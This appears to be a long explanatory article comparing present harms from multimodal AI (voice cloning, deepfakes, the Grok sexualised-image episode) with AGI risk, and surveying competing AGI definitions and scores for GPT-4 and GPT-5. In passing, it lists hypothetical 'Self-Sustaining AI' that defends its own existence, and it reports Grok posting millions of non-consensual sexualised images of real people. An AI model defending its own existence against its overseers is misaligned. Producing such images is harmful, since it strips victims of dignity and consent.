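# The risks of today's multimodal AI models and of artificial general intelligence, and how definitions of AGI shape policy

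## What multimodal models are, and how their risks came to be set against those of AGI

A multimodal model is an AI model that takes in or produces more than one kind of data, such as text, images, sound and video. ChatGPT and Google's Gemini are familiar examples, but the class also includes small programs that only read text aloud in a copied voice. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks, though there is no agreed test for this. Since about 2023, researchers, companies and legislators have argued over whether safety work and law should give priority to the harm people already do with multimodal models, through fraud, faked images and careless use, or to the danger from more general systems. The argument is hard to settle partly because AGI has several incompatible definitions, some of which appear in contracts, bills and government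 orders.

### How a multimodal model works

Most general multimodal models have a language model at their core, a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of a text. *Frontier AI Ethics* (Lazar, 2024) describes how developers usually train one. They split a very large body of text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and adjust the network until it predicts missing tokens well. They then fine-tune it on examples of helpful answers, and after that on human judgements of which of two answers is better. The network can also learn from pictures and recordings if developers can turn them into tokens, or into something it can process in the same way.

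The Swiss public project Apertus publishes its data and code, so its method is easy to follow. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) reports that a separate program divides each image into blocks of 16 by 16 pixels and replaces each block with one code from a fixed list of 131,072. An image of 512 by 512 pixels becomes a grid of 32 by 32 codes, or 1,024 tokens. A similar program turns sound into 40 codes a second, so a minute of speech takes up 2,400 tokens. The developers added both sets of codes to the model's existing vocabulary of text tokens, which roughly doubled it to 266,440 entries, and did not change the model's architecture. The network therefore processes an image as a sequence of tokens, as it does text. Training starts with images and recordings alone, then moves on to pairs, such as a photograph with its caption or a recording with its transcript, from which the network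 learns which codes go with which words.

The common alternative to a list of codes is an encoder, a smaller network that handles only images or only sound. It turns its input into vectors (long lists of numbers), and a further layer fits those vectors to the ones the language model uses internally. Some recent models, including Google's Gemma 4 12B, drop the encoder and take in raw patches of the image almost directly. *From Models to Systems* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that continuous tokens like these need not resemble language. With either method, visual data and words pass through the same layers, and the network does not depend on a written description of the picture. A user can therefore photograph a broken boiler and ask what the red light means.

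Apertus 1.5 accepts pictures and sound but answers only in text. To produce media, a system has to reverse the conversion. *UniAudio 2.0* (2026) describes a widely used method for sound, in which a codec (a compression program) converts recordings into tokens and a network learns to predict sequences of those tokens, much as a language model predicts text. A decoder then turns the predicted tokens back into a waveform. Many image and video generators use a different technique, called diffusion. Developers add random noise to real pictures and train a network to remove it. To generate a new picture, the network starts from pure noise and gradually removes it, guided at each step by the user's text. Video generators do this across many frames at once, so that a face stays the same from one frame to the next.

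An agent is a model that runs in a loop. In Lazar's account, the language model is the "executive centre" of a larger system, where it calls on a tool, evaluates the result and decides on the next step without a person approving each one. When the tool is an ordinary computer, the surrounding software sends the model a picture of the screen. The model returns a command, such as a click at a certain position or a line of typing, and the software carries it out and sends a new picture. Multimodality thus lets an agent act through many programs built for people, so the harm it might do is no longer limited to what someone reads, sees or hears.

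### Narrow generators and general assistants

A voice cloner and a general assistant are both multimodal, and the debate about risk often runs them together. They are very different machines.

A narrow generator makes only one kind of media. *Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers* (2023) introduced an early example, the voice model VALL-E, which needs only a three-second recording to imitate a speaker who was not in its training data. It is trained to maximise $p(C \mid x, \tilde{C})$, the probability of the correct sound codes $C$ given the phonemes $x$ of the text to be spoken and the codes $\tilde{C}$ of the short recording. The phonemes supply the content and the recording supplies the voice. The model receives no other input, so it cannot determine who the speaker is or what the words are for.

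Such models have since become small. *ZONOS3-Mini Technical Report* (Clark, Mejjoute and colleagues, 2026) describes a voice cloner from the company Zyphra whose main network has 886 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), of which about 100 million are active for any one token. The company says it runs in real time on a laptop or smartphone. On an automated scale of 0 to 100 for how alike two voices are, the clones averaged 81.2 across 55 test sets, while genuine second recordings of the same speakers averaged 73.8. This doesn't show that the clones are more convincing than the real speakers, because the developer produced the figures itself and used the same scoring model in training, and the score doesn't measure how alike the voices sound to people. But the model's weights are public, and most people already carry a smartphone.

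A general assistant, by contrast, takes on whatever task the user describes. LongCat-Flash-Omni, for example, accepts any combination of text, sound, images and video and replies in text or speech. The *LongCat-Flash-Omni Technical Report* (2025) describes its vision encoder, audio encoder and audio decoder as light components attached to a large language model. Each has roughly 600 million parameters, about the size of a stand-alone voice cloner. The system is general because the language model can follow instructions, summarise, translate and reason.

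This difference matters for any claim about which capabilities a given harm requires. A fraudster who wants to phone a pensioner in her grandson's voice can produce the voice with a narrow generator, but must still choose the victim, invent the story and time the call. A general assistant might take over some of that work, and an agent might carry out parts of it unattended. Commercial products make the distinction harder to draw because an app such as ChatGPT bundles several models, so a harm done "with a multimodal assistant" may not depend on the assistant's generality at all. The means of prevention also differ. Developers who host an assistant on their own servers can filter its inputs and outputs, as Lazar describes, but a voice model downloaded to a user's phone runs without passing through a developer's servers.

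### AGI and the kinds of risk

The term AGI goes back at least to 1997, when Mark Gubrud used it in a conference paper on nanotechnology and international security. METR's *AGI*, a briefing from an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, quotes his definition of AGI as systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", can reason with general knowledge, and are usable in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need human intelligence. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI by performance at work rather than by comparison with the brain, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A system might meet one of these definitions but not the other, and there are many other competing definitions.

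"Risk" also covers several kinds of harm. Misuse is harm that someone deliberately causes with an AI system, as in the telephone fraud. An accident is harm that nobody intends. In 2017, for example, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after a machine translation turned his Facebook post, "good morning" in Arabic, into "attack them" in Hebrew. Societal harm builds up across many uses and can do so even if none of them is criminal or faulty, for instance when large amounts of synthetic text make every source harder to trust, or when a few companies come to control a technology that everyone depends on. Loss of control is harm from AI systems that act against the wishes of the people responsible for them and that those people cannot easily stop.

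The literature's accounts of risks from present models and from AGI overlap, though loss of control is more readily associated with AGI, and misuse, accidents and societal harm with present models. METR's list of dangers from AGI includes biological weapons and cyberattacks, which are misuse. The same briefing adds that its scenarios overlap and could arise, to a lesser degree, from systems that fall short of AGI. The disagreement about AGI therefore involves more than one kind of harm, and much of it concerns misuse and how capable a model must be before misuse becomes catastrophic.

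### From "Stochastic Parrots" to the extinction statement

The main reference point in the current debate is a paper about text models, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. In it, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) asked whether language models could be too big, at a time when the best known, GPT-3, had 175 billion parameters. They began with environmental harm, citing an estimate that one training procedure had emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about five tonnes a year for an average person. They then argued that text from the internet overrepresents some groups and their prejudices, and that when developers collect more of it than they can document, nobody can trace what a model has absorbed. They also covered misuse, citing an experiment in which other researchers had GPT-3 write as a conspiracy theorist, producing text that could fill an extremist recruitment board.

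The title comes from the paper's account of what a language model is: a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, guided by probabilities and without reference to meaning. Readers supply the meaning themselves, because people can hardly help hearing an intention behind fluent language. This makes the theory and the list of harms into one argument. If damage comes from fluent output and a trusting reader, then the machine needs no understanding to cause it, and waiting for cleverer machines before worrying would be a mistake. (Whether the theory carries over to models that learn from pictures paired with words is a further question, since the paper rests its case on training data that contained form alone.)

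Two years later, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. The letter, which its web page dates to 22 March, cites "Stochastic Parrots" as supporting research, although that paper's authors disliked the letter. The risks it raises range from propaganda and lost jobs to "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". Most of the remedies it proposes are practical, such as auditing, liability for harm, and watermarks to tell real media from synthetic. The letter has since gathered more than 31,000 signatures.

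Gebru, Margaret Mitchell and their co-authors replied on 31 March through the DAIR Institute (2023), which Gebru founded. They endorsed the call for watermarking, which they said they had proposed themselves, and agreed that unelected technology leaders should not make such decisions. They rejected nearly everything else. They wrote that talk of "powerful digital minds" served longtermism, a philosophy that gives great moral weight to the far future, and drew attention away from harms already under way: the exploitation of workers, the taking of data, an "explosion of synthetic media", and the concentration of power in a few hands. They said it also shifted responsibility from companies to machines. *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* (Reuters, 2023) quotes Mitchell as saying, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," and reports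 her objection that nobody could say what counted as more powerful than GPT-4.

The reply overstated its case in claiming that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms. The letter had raised machine-made propaganda and called for watermarking, a measure the reply praised. The two documents overlapped at least on synthetic media. They disagreed about what the measures were for and whether a forecast about future systems should decide what regulators did first.

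On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to the Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Goudarzi (2023), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, reported more than 350 signatories. In a preamble quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the Center acknowledged "a broad spectrum of important and urgent risks" and explained that it had kept the statement short to make the most severe ones easier to discuss. The sentence itself does not name any present harm, call for a particular law, or mention AGI.

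In 2024 Lazar described a research community split into "two polarised camps". One saw the new models as the old extractive technology business at its worst, and the other saw them as the start of something that might end humanity. He thought the critics of present harm had stronger evidence, while the case for extinction risk was more speculative and often relied on extrapolation. He also thought both camps were missing the risks in between, such as agents that are nowhere near godlike but might still attack computer networks autonomously.

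This debate involves three separate questions, which people tend to answer together. The first is whether serious harm requires general intelligence, or whether a determined criminal with a voice cloner can cause it. The second is whether present models are approaching general intelligence, which some people now say has already arrived. The third is what follows for policy, where the wording of a rule matters as much as its aim. The Institute for Law & AI's *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, which collected 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI, notes that American export rules of the 1990s set a numerical threshold for a "high-performance computer", which officials had to revise six times within a decade.

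## How AGI is defined, and how each definition scores a model

Most definitions of AGI use one of four criteria: paid work, performance across a wide range of tasks, a human-like set of mental abilities, or skill at learning new things. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in 2025, is the best example of how much a model's score can depend on the definition, because researchers have scored it in several ways.

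### Economic definitions

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform people at "most economically valuable work". *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024), a critical study of AGI definitions, describes two more economic tests. The computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed an "employment test", which measures progress by the share of human jobs that AI programs can do acceptably. Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar proposed giving a system $100,000 and seeing whether it could turn the money into $1 million within several months. METR lists two tests that look only at results: 10 per cent growth in the world economy, and a reported threshold of $100 billion in profits, linked to OpenAI's contract with Microsoft.

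Economic results are a poor guide to a system's ability. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) points out that a narrow technology such as the iPhone can bring in billions of dollars without having general intelligence. A very capable system could also fail the growth test only because firms were slow to adopt it or regulators kept it out of hospitals and courts.

The charter's wording includes autonomy, which most later definitions leave out or treat separately. It does not exclude manual work, whereas METR's working definition covers only non-physical work, done at an expert level and including projects that last for months. A system that could run an accounts department but not change a tyre might therefore meet METR's definition but not OpenAI's. The charter also does not specify which jobs to sample, how reliable a system must be or who decides whether it qualifies.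 OpenAI, which wrote the charter, has a commercial interest in that decision. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, compares this to a safety standard written by the firm it regulates, which may be technically sound but still gives outsiders reason to be suspicious. Aguilera Briones concludes that nobody can say whether current systems meet an economic definition until there is evidence of how far they replace workers.

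Small changes in wording also shift the forecast date by decades. Aguilera Briones cites expert surveys with a median forecast of 2047 for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, but 2116 for full automation of labour. The 69-year gap is hard to explain unless people keep their jobs for reasons other than cost.

### The "Levels of AGI" grid

In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a grid for defining AGI instead of a single threshold. One axis is performance, from Level 0 (no AI) to Level 5, and the other is generality, which is either narrow or general. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), an "Emerging" system (Level 1) equals or slightly beats an unskilled person, a "Competent" one reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" one at least the 90th, a "Virtuoso" one the 99th, and a "Superhuman"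 one outperforms everybody.

The grid's separate columns for narrow and general AI matter for multimodal models. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces the grid with its examples, which include the image generators Imagen and DALL-E 2 as "Expert Narrow AI" and the game-playing programs Deep Blue and AlphaGo as "Virtuoso Narrow AI". Chatbots such as ChatGPT appear in the general column, but only at "Emerging". An image generator from 2022 therefore ranks higher on the performance axis than the assistants people usually have in mind when they talk about AGI. According to Aguilera Briones, "Competent AGI" best matches what most people previously meant by the term. That level requires a system to perform most tasks at least as well as the median skilled person. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), by Kasirzadeh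 and Gabriel, notes that no system had reached it as of about 2024, according to the grid.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also criticise the grid for treating generality as something a system either has or lacks, even though one model might handle five kinds of task and another five hundred. They propose five levels of generality as well, and the fourth requires an agent to operate successfully in most domains of human cognitive work.

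Morris and colleagues' grid covers only non-physical tasks. They put autonomy on a separate scale, which *On the Evaluation of Engineering Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) lists as running from tool through consultant, collaborator and expert to agent. This separation is useful for thinking about risk, because the same model can answer questions for one customer and run unattended for another. A practical weakness of the grid is that it supplies percentiles without a fixed set of tasks or a sample of people, so whoever places a system on it has to choose both.

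Google DeepMind tried to fill that gap in March 2026. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, divide cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text, movements or computer commands), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. Problem solving and social cognition combine several of these. Evaluators would test a system on each faculty with private tasks that it has not seen, have a third party check the results, and give the same tasks to people under the same conditions. The system's score on a faculty is the percentage of the human sample that it beats. (One of the paper's authors, Shane Legg, coined the term AGI independently in 2001, without knowing of Gubrud's earlier use.)

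The grid compares a system with adults who are skilled at the task, while the newer standard from Burnell and colleagues uses a representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school. A model that translates better than half of those adults may still translate much worse than the median translator. The newer standard is stricter in one respect, because a low score on even one of the ten faculties marks the system as having a significant weakness. Burnell and colleagues do not yet score any real model, and show only the profiles of three hypothetical ones. They also exclude propensities, such as how willing a system is to take risks and how well it is aligned with human values. Even a perfect profile would therefore not show how a system tends to behave, which is most of what matters for loss of control.

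### The AGI Score

Hendrycks and 32 co-authors, among them Yoshua Bengio and the psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus, define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in the range of its mental abilities and its skill at each. They divide these abilities using the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the model behind most modern intelligence tests. Psychologists built the theory by giving people many different tests and using factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of scores that rise and fall together. The resulting hierarchy has general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and visual processing below it, and dozens of narrow abilities below those.

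From the broad abilities Hendrycks and colleagues derive ten domains and give each a weight of 10 points, so that 100 points means AGI.

| Domain | Examples of what the tests cover | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | long documents, composition, proofreading | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | arithmetic, geometry, calculus | 4 | 10 |
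| On-the-spot reasoning | finding a rule, planning, inferring what others believe | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | holding digits, sounds or pictures in mind | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | recalling yesterday's conversation | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | fluent recall without inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | recognising images, rotating shapes, solving mazes | 0 | 4 |
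| Auditory processing | recognising speech, speaking naturally, keeping rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | reading speed, reaction time, moving a pointer | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

The current version of the paper gives GPT-5's total as 58 in one place and 57 in another. The totals differ because the summary table gives working memory 5 points, but the itemised scores add up to 4 (2 for text, 0 for sound, 1 for images and 1 for links between them).

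By the definition Hendrycks and colleagues use, multimodality is itself a step towards AGI. Vision and hearing carry 20 of the 100 points, and the parts of working memory that involve sound or images carry another 8, so a system that handled only text could not score more than 72, however well it reasoned. GPT-5 scored 30 points more than GPT-4, and 12 of those points depended on handling something other than text. Ten came from vision and hearing, where the tested version of GPT-4 scored zero. The other two were the entire gain in working memory, which came from images and links between media.

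GPT-5's subscores are uneven even within hearing and within vision. It earned all 4 points for transcribing speech and 2 of the 3 for its own voice, but none for judging whether invented words rhyme, repeating a rhythm or telling which of two notes is higher. It could recognise and generate some images, but it scored zero for visual reasoning, which includes picking out a rotated shape. The AGI Score is not designed to measure danger, and a tool with a very low score can still be dangerous. For example, a stand-alone voice cloner, which a telephone fraudster might use, would earn at most the 3 points for voice.

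Hendrycks and colleagues list several other kinds of AI that matter strategically and could arrive before or after AGI, including "Pandemic AI", which could engineer new pathogens, and "Cyberwarfare AI", which could carry out elaborate attacks on infrastructure. The list also covers autonomy, as "Self-Sustaining AI" that can acquire resources and defend its own existence. Neither autonomy nor bodily skill earns points in the AGI Score. The psychological theory is wider, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) lists smell, touch and the control of movement among its broad abilities. Reliability counts for only 4 points, awarded for not inventing facts, and GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on this.

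The standard behind the total score is less clear than it looks. Hendrycks and colleagues provide task descriptions and examples instead of a fixed exam, and expect people to do the grading themselves, so two graders may reach different totals. They also explain that 100 points represents someone who has mastered every tested area, which goes well beyond having a degree. Many well-educated adults have forgotten their calculus and cannot say which musical note is out of place. Burnell and colleagues object that existing measures, including this one, lack robust comparisons with human performance. Without those comparisons, nobody knows how far below 100 a typical graduate would score.

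Researchers also disagree about whether a model's tools should count towards its score. Many AI products make up for a missing long-term memory by feeding old conversations back into the model, or for unreliable recall by letting it search the web. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and warn that they create an illusion of generality. Burnell and colleagues prefer to test the whole system with its built-in tools, because that is what people will use. They admit that a model's apparent intelligence then depends on the software around it. The same product could score zero for memory under the first approach and quite well under the second.

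A more basic doubt is that tests made for people may not measure the same thing in machines. People who remember strings of digits well also tend to reason well, so a short test can indicate a broad ability. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) argues that this link needs separate evidence for AI models. It cites a study that ranked language models by their scores on human psychological tests. The ranking did not match how the models behaved on related practical tasks, and for sexism and racism it ran the opposite way. This evidence is indirect, since sexism is an attitude and the AGI Score measures abilities, but it suggests caution about interpreting a model's 9 points for knowledge as one would a person's score.

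These scores are for older models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025. In August 2026, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed scores for only those two. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, published in November 2026, still uses the Hendrycks paper's original scores. No 2026 model seems to have a published AGI Score.

### What averaging hides

Adding up the ten domain scores is the same as taking their arithmetic mean, so a strength in one domain can make up for a weakness in another. Expressed as percentages, GPT-5's domain scores are 90, 100, 100, 70, 40, 0, 40, 40, 60 and 30, and their arithmetic mean is 57. Their geometric mean, which is the tenth root of their product, is zero because one of the scores is zero.

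Hendrycks and colleagues see the problem. They note that a system with 90 points overall but none for storing memories would suffer from a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile beside the total. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, goes further and changes the formula. Fourati argues that general intelligence requires adequate ability in every essential area, as an engine requires every essential part, and uses the family of generalised means

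$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

where $s_i$ is the score in domain $i$, $n$ is the number of domains, and $p$ controls how far strengths may offset weaknesses. At $p = 1$ this is the arithmetic mean. As $p$ approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and at $p = -1$ it is the harmonic mean, which is stricter still. To avoid choosing one value, Fourati averages $M_p$ over the whole range from $-1$ to $1$:

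$$\mathrm{AGI}_{\mathrm{AUC}} = \frac{1}{2}\int_{-1}^{1} M_p \, dp$$

Fourati starts from a total score of 58 for GPT-5. The score falls to 50 at $p = 0.5$ and to zero at $p = -0.5$, and its average over the range of $p$ is 24. GPT-4 has a total of 27 and an average of 7.

At $p = 0$, Fourati reports a score of 16 for GPT-5, although the true geometric mean is zero. The paper's formula replaces any zero with one millionth so that zeros don't break the calculation. If it had used one trillionth instead, the score would have been about 4. The average over the whole range of $p$ depends less on this constant, and is roughly 22 without it.

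The stricter means are also very sensitive to scores near zero. Fourati imagines a successor to GPT-5 that differs only in its score for storing memories, which rises from 0 to 30 per cent. The arithmetic mean rises by 3 points, while the geometric mean jumps from zero to about 55. That jump would look like a revolution on a chart, even though the system would still remember poorly.

How much a single zero should count depends on which abilities are essential, and a formula can't determine that. A well-educated adult who has been deaf from birth might score zero for auditory processing, and therefore zero overall by the geometric mean, but would still have general intelligence. Someone who couldn't form new memories would also score zero overall, but would need constant help. Fourati's argument is persuasive for memory, which almost any long piece of work requires, but much weaker for rhythm.

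### Learning efficiency

François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, argues that performance doesn't show intelligence, even when averaged across many tasks. With enough training data, a developer can make a system perform well at almost any task, much as a student can memorise past papers. In 2019 Chollet proposed defining intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill at tasks new to it. By this definition, if two systems reach the same level on an unfamiliar task, the more intelligent is the one that needed less practice and had less relevant knowledge built in.

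The ARC-AGI tests put this into practice with puzzles. Each puzzle in the first two versions shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. People generally find this easy. Aguilera Briones reports that the best entry in the 2025 competition solved 24 per cent of the private set. Fourati reports scores on ARC-AGI-2, the second version, of about 18 per cent for GPT-5 Pro and 10 per cent for GPT-5 at its "High" setting.

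Fourati argues that the coherence-based measure is supported because these figures are close to GPT-5's 24 per cent. This is weak evidence, since two percentages on unrelated scales can easily be close by chance. Fourati's own second example counts against the measure. It gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro 67 per cent on a set of 17 ordinary benchmarks, but the model scores 31 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, which is in that set.

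This definition gives a system no credit for most of what people use AI for, such as knowing medicine, speaking naturally or running a project. It also sets no score at which learning becomes "general". Chollet and the ARC Prize organisation, which runs the tests, set the standard and have raised it as models improved. The third version of the tests replaces still puzzles with unfamiliar interactive environments. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores below half of one per cent for both models. Later models have far exceeded those scores.

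The definition concerns how much experience a system needs in order to learn, but the published score is the share of puzzles it solved. That share indicates learning efficiency only to the extent that the puzzles are new to the model. A developer could raise the score by training the model on a million similar puzzles, without making it learn any faster. This is why the organisers keep some puzzles private, and why each version of the test eventually becomes less useful as a measure of learning efficiency.

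### The values in a definition

Aguilera Briones used several types of AGI definition to assess the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, only a definition that measured task performance alone supported the claim. The psychometric definition, the learning-efficiency definition and one that ranks systems by level of capability did not support it, and the result under the economic definition was inconclusive. The author chose the definitions and did all the scoring, so this is an illustration and not an independent test. But little of the disagreement between the definitions comes from missing facts about the systems.

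Blili-Hamelin and colleagues trace disagreements of this kind to the word "intelligence" itself, which is what philosophers call a thick concept because it both describes and evaluates, as "health" does. To call behaviour intelligent is partly to approve of it, so anyone who defines intelligence has to decide which behaviour deserves approval. A century ago, the psychologist Edwin Boring was already complaining that intelligence had come to mean whatever intelligence tests test. Later critics have argued that factor analysis can show that test scores are correlated without showing why. Disability advocates add that standard tests ignore how people manage with support from others. A definition of AGI that borrows its tests from human psychology is open to the same disputes.

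OpenAI's charter measures AGI by paid work, and so gives less weight to raising a child or caring for a parent than to selling advertisements. Morris and colleagues reject economic value as the sole standard, but they exclude physical tasks without explaining why. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues find this puzzling, because physical tasks are no harder to test. They mention a test proposed by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a machine must go into an unfamiliar American home and make coffee. The test is clear, and a chatbot would fail it. Definitions also differ on whether to count only results or also how a system reaches them. "Levels of AGI" counts only results, so it does not consider consciousness or childlike development. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that such choices influence which research gets funded.

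The AGI Score expresses similar judgements as numbers. It gives hearing the same weight as reasoning, and Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that equal weighting is one of many reasonable choices. They also acknowledge that their examples are specific to English and to particular cultures, and one of the knowledge questions is about who is president of the United States.

Once a task is fixed, whether GPT-5 can do it, such as recalling yesterday's shopping list, is a question of fact, and people with different politics should get the same answer. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues do not consider the value choices behind a definition a flaw. They want the people who make those choices to state them openly and the public to take part, because a few companies now decide largely by themselves what counts as success. But stating a value openly does not give legislators a test. OpenAI's phrase "economically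 valuable work" shows what the company cares about, but gives a court no way to decide whether a given system has reached it. The AGI Score is closer to a test, but anyone who wrote it into a law would also have to appoint the graders.

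## The case that synthetic images, voices and video already do serious harm

One can argue for putting present harm first without settling whether any model meets a definition of AGI. Someone who wants to humiliate a classmate or rob a pensioner by telephone already has a motive and a victim, and can usually plan well enough. Until recently, they lacked a convincing picture or voice. Present models supply synthetic media, meaning images, sound or video that AI has made or altered, at almost no cost. "Stochastic Parrots" argued that a machine that produces text can do damage without understanding anything, and the same argument extends to pictures and sound.

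### Who gets hurt in reported incidents

*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest evidence for this view. The researchers, at Carnegie Mellon University, selected the 499 cases in which a generative system was at fault from two public databases of AI incidents, whose entries people submit and review by hand. Two of the researchers classified each case by the system's output, the people harmed, the kind of harm and the failures involved. They trained on a tenth of the cases, coded the rest separately, and settled every disagreement by discussion. A case could have up to two harms and any number of failures.

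The most common category was harm to autonomy, which was mostly impersonation. In 301 of the 499 cases, the problem involved how a person used the system, and in 198 of those the person meant to hurt someone. Technical faults were rarer. Hallucination, where a model states false information as fact, contributed to 56 cases, and a failed safety feature to 13. Hallucination was common in the 219 cases involving text output, while malicious use was the most common failure in the other 280, which involved images, video, sound or mixed output.

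Most of the people harmed had not used the system that harmed them. In all but one case of harm to autonomy, the victim was someone other than the user. By contrast, an earlier analysis of 639 incidents involving AI of all kinds found that the victim was usually the user and that nobody had intended the harm. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to generative AI itself. They conclude that a developer loses little by ignoring the subject of a faked photograph, because she was never a customer who could complain or leave.

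These proportions describe what gets reported, and the researchers warn that their sample is probably not representative. Deepfakes (synthetic media that pass for a real person or event) make good news stories, while companies have no duty to publish the faults they find in testing, and employees who secretly use a chatbot at work don't report it. Harms that build up slowly, such as a loss of critical thinking, have no single event to report. When a record left unclear whether anyone had been hurt, the researchers coded the worst plausible outcome, as they did for a woman whose chatbot persuaded her to have her dog put down. Counting events can also hide scale, because a database gives one entry to a single faked telephone call and might give only one to an episode that produces millions of images.

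### Sexual images of real people, and the Grok episode

Making a fake nude of a neighbour used to take an evening and some skill with photo-editing software, but with an image model it takes only a photograph and a short request. Most other harmful uses of deepfakes depend on fooling someone, but a woman whose colleagues pass round a fake sexual image of her suffers even if they all know it is fake. Labels and watermarks therefore do little for her. Michelle Ding and Harini Suresh, cited by Li and colleagues, make this point about detection in general. Laws such as the American TAKE IT DOWN Act require platforms to remove such images, but the victim still has to find them.

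In the 499 incidents, whenever reporters could identify the tool behind such images, it was built on an open-source model, which anyone can download and run without the developer's filters. Grok, by contrast, is a general chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on its own servers. It has an account on X, the social network Musk also owns. According to Newswav, the Grok episode began on 29 December 2025, when X offered users a feature for altering photographs of real people. Users could ask Grok to remove a person's clothes or show them in a bikini or a sexual pose, and Grok posted the results publicly. X limited the feature to paying users on 9 January 2026 and added technical restrictions on 14 January.

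Several groups tried to measure what had happened in between. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, drew a random sample of 20,000 images from those Grok made between 29 December and 8 January. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, an AI-assisted analysis classed 12,995 of them, or 65 per cent, as sexualised. Applied to a total of about 4.6 million images, that share gives roughly 3 million sexualised images, of which almost 2 million showed women. The New York Times' *Musk’s AI chatbot flooded X with millions of sexualised images in days* estimates that Grok made at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women over nine days. The newspaper ran 525,000 images from the first week of January through two AI models, one to find women and one to judge whether the image was sexual, and reporters checked a selection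 by hand. The two teams used different samples and reached similar numbers for women, so a gross error in either estimate is unlikely.

The figure for children is less exact. The sample contained 101 sexualised images of people who appeared to be children, from which the Center estimated a total of about 23,000. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000, and mistakes in judging age from a picture would add to the uncertainty. The method doesn't support treating the estimate as a minimum or as a count of illegal images, as some later accounts do. Even the low end is a very large number of sexualised images of children for eleven days. One of the images was made from a selfie that a schoolgirl had taken before school. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, 29 per cent of the sampled images of children were still on X on 15 January,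 and Grok's separate app reportedly continued to undress real people in images after X had restricted the feature.

The large estimates do not show how many of the people depicted were real or had objected, since a sexualised image may show an invented person or come from a user's own photograph. A smaller study addresses part of this question. The Guardian's *Hundreds of nonconsensual AI images being created by Grok on X* reports that a doctoral researcher at Trinity College Dublin analysed about 500 posts and found that nearly three-quarters asked for non-consensual images of real women or minors with items of clothing removed or added. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) covers over 20,000 images and classes 53 per cent as containing people in "minimal attire", of whom 81 per cent appeared to be women. It also classes 2 per cent of the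 images as showing people who looked 18 or younger. That group includes 18-year-old adults and images that were not sexual, so the figure does not contradict the Center's much lower share.

X first blamed its users. Its safety account announced that people who made illegal content with Grok would face consequences, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). Users asked for the images, so a study that sorts cases by their nearest cause would classify the episode as malicious use. But xAI decided what its model would refuse, and X decided to offer the feature to a mass audience. Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, when Grok had tens of millions of users, according to internal documents cited in Vergnolle's *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2026). X's later restrictions suggest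 that the companies could have acted sooner.

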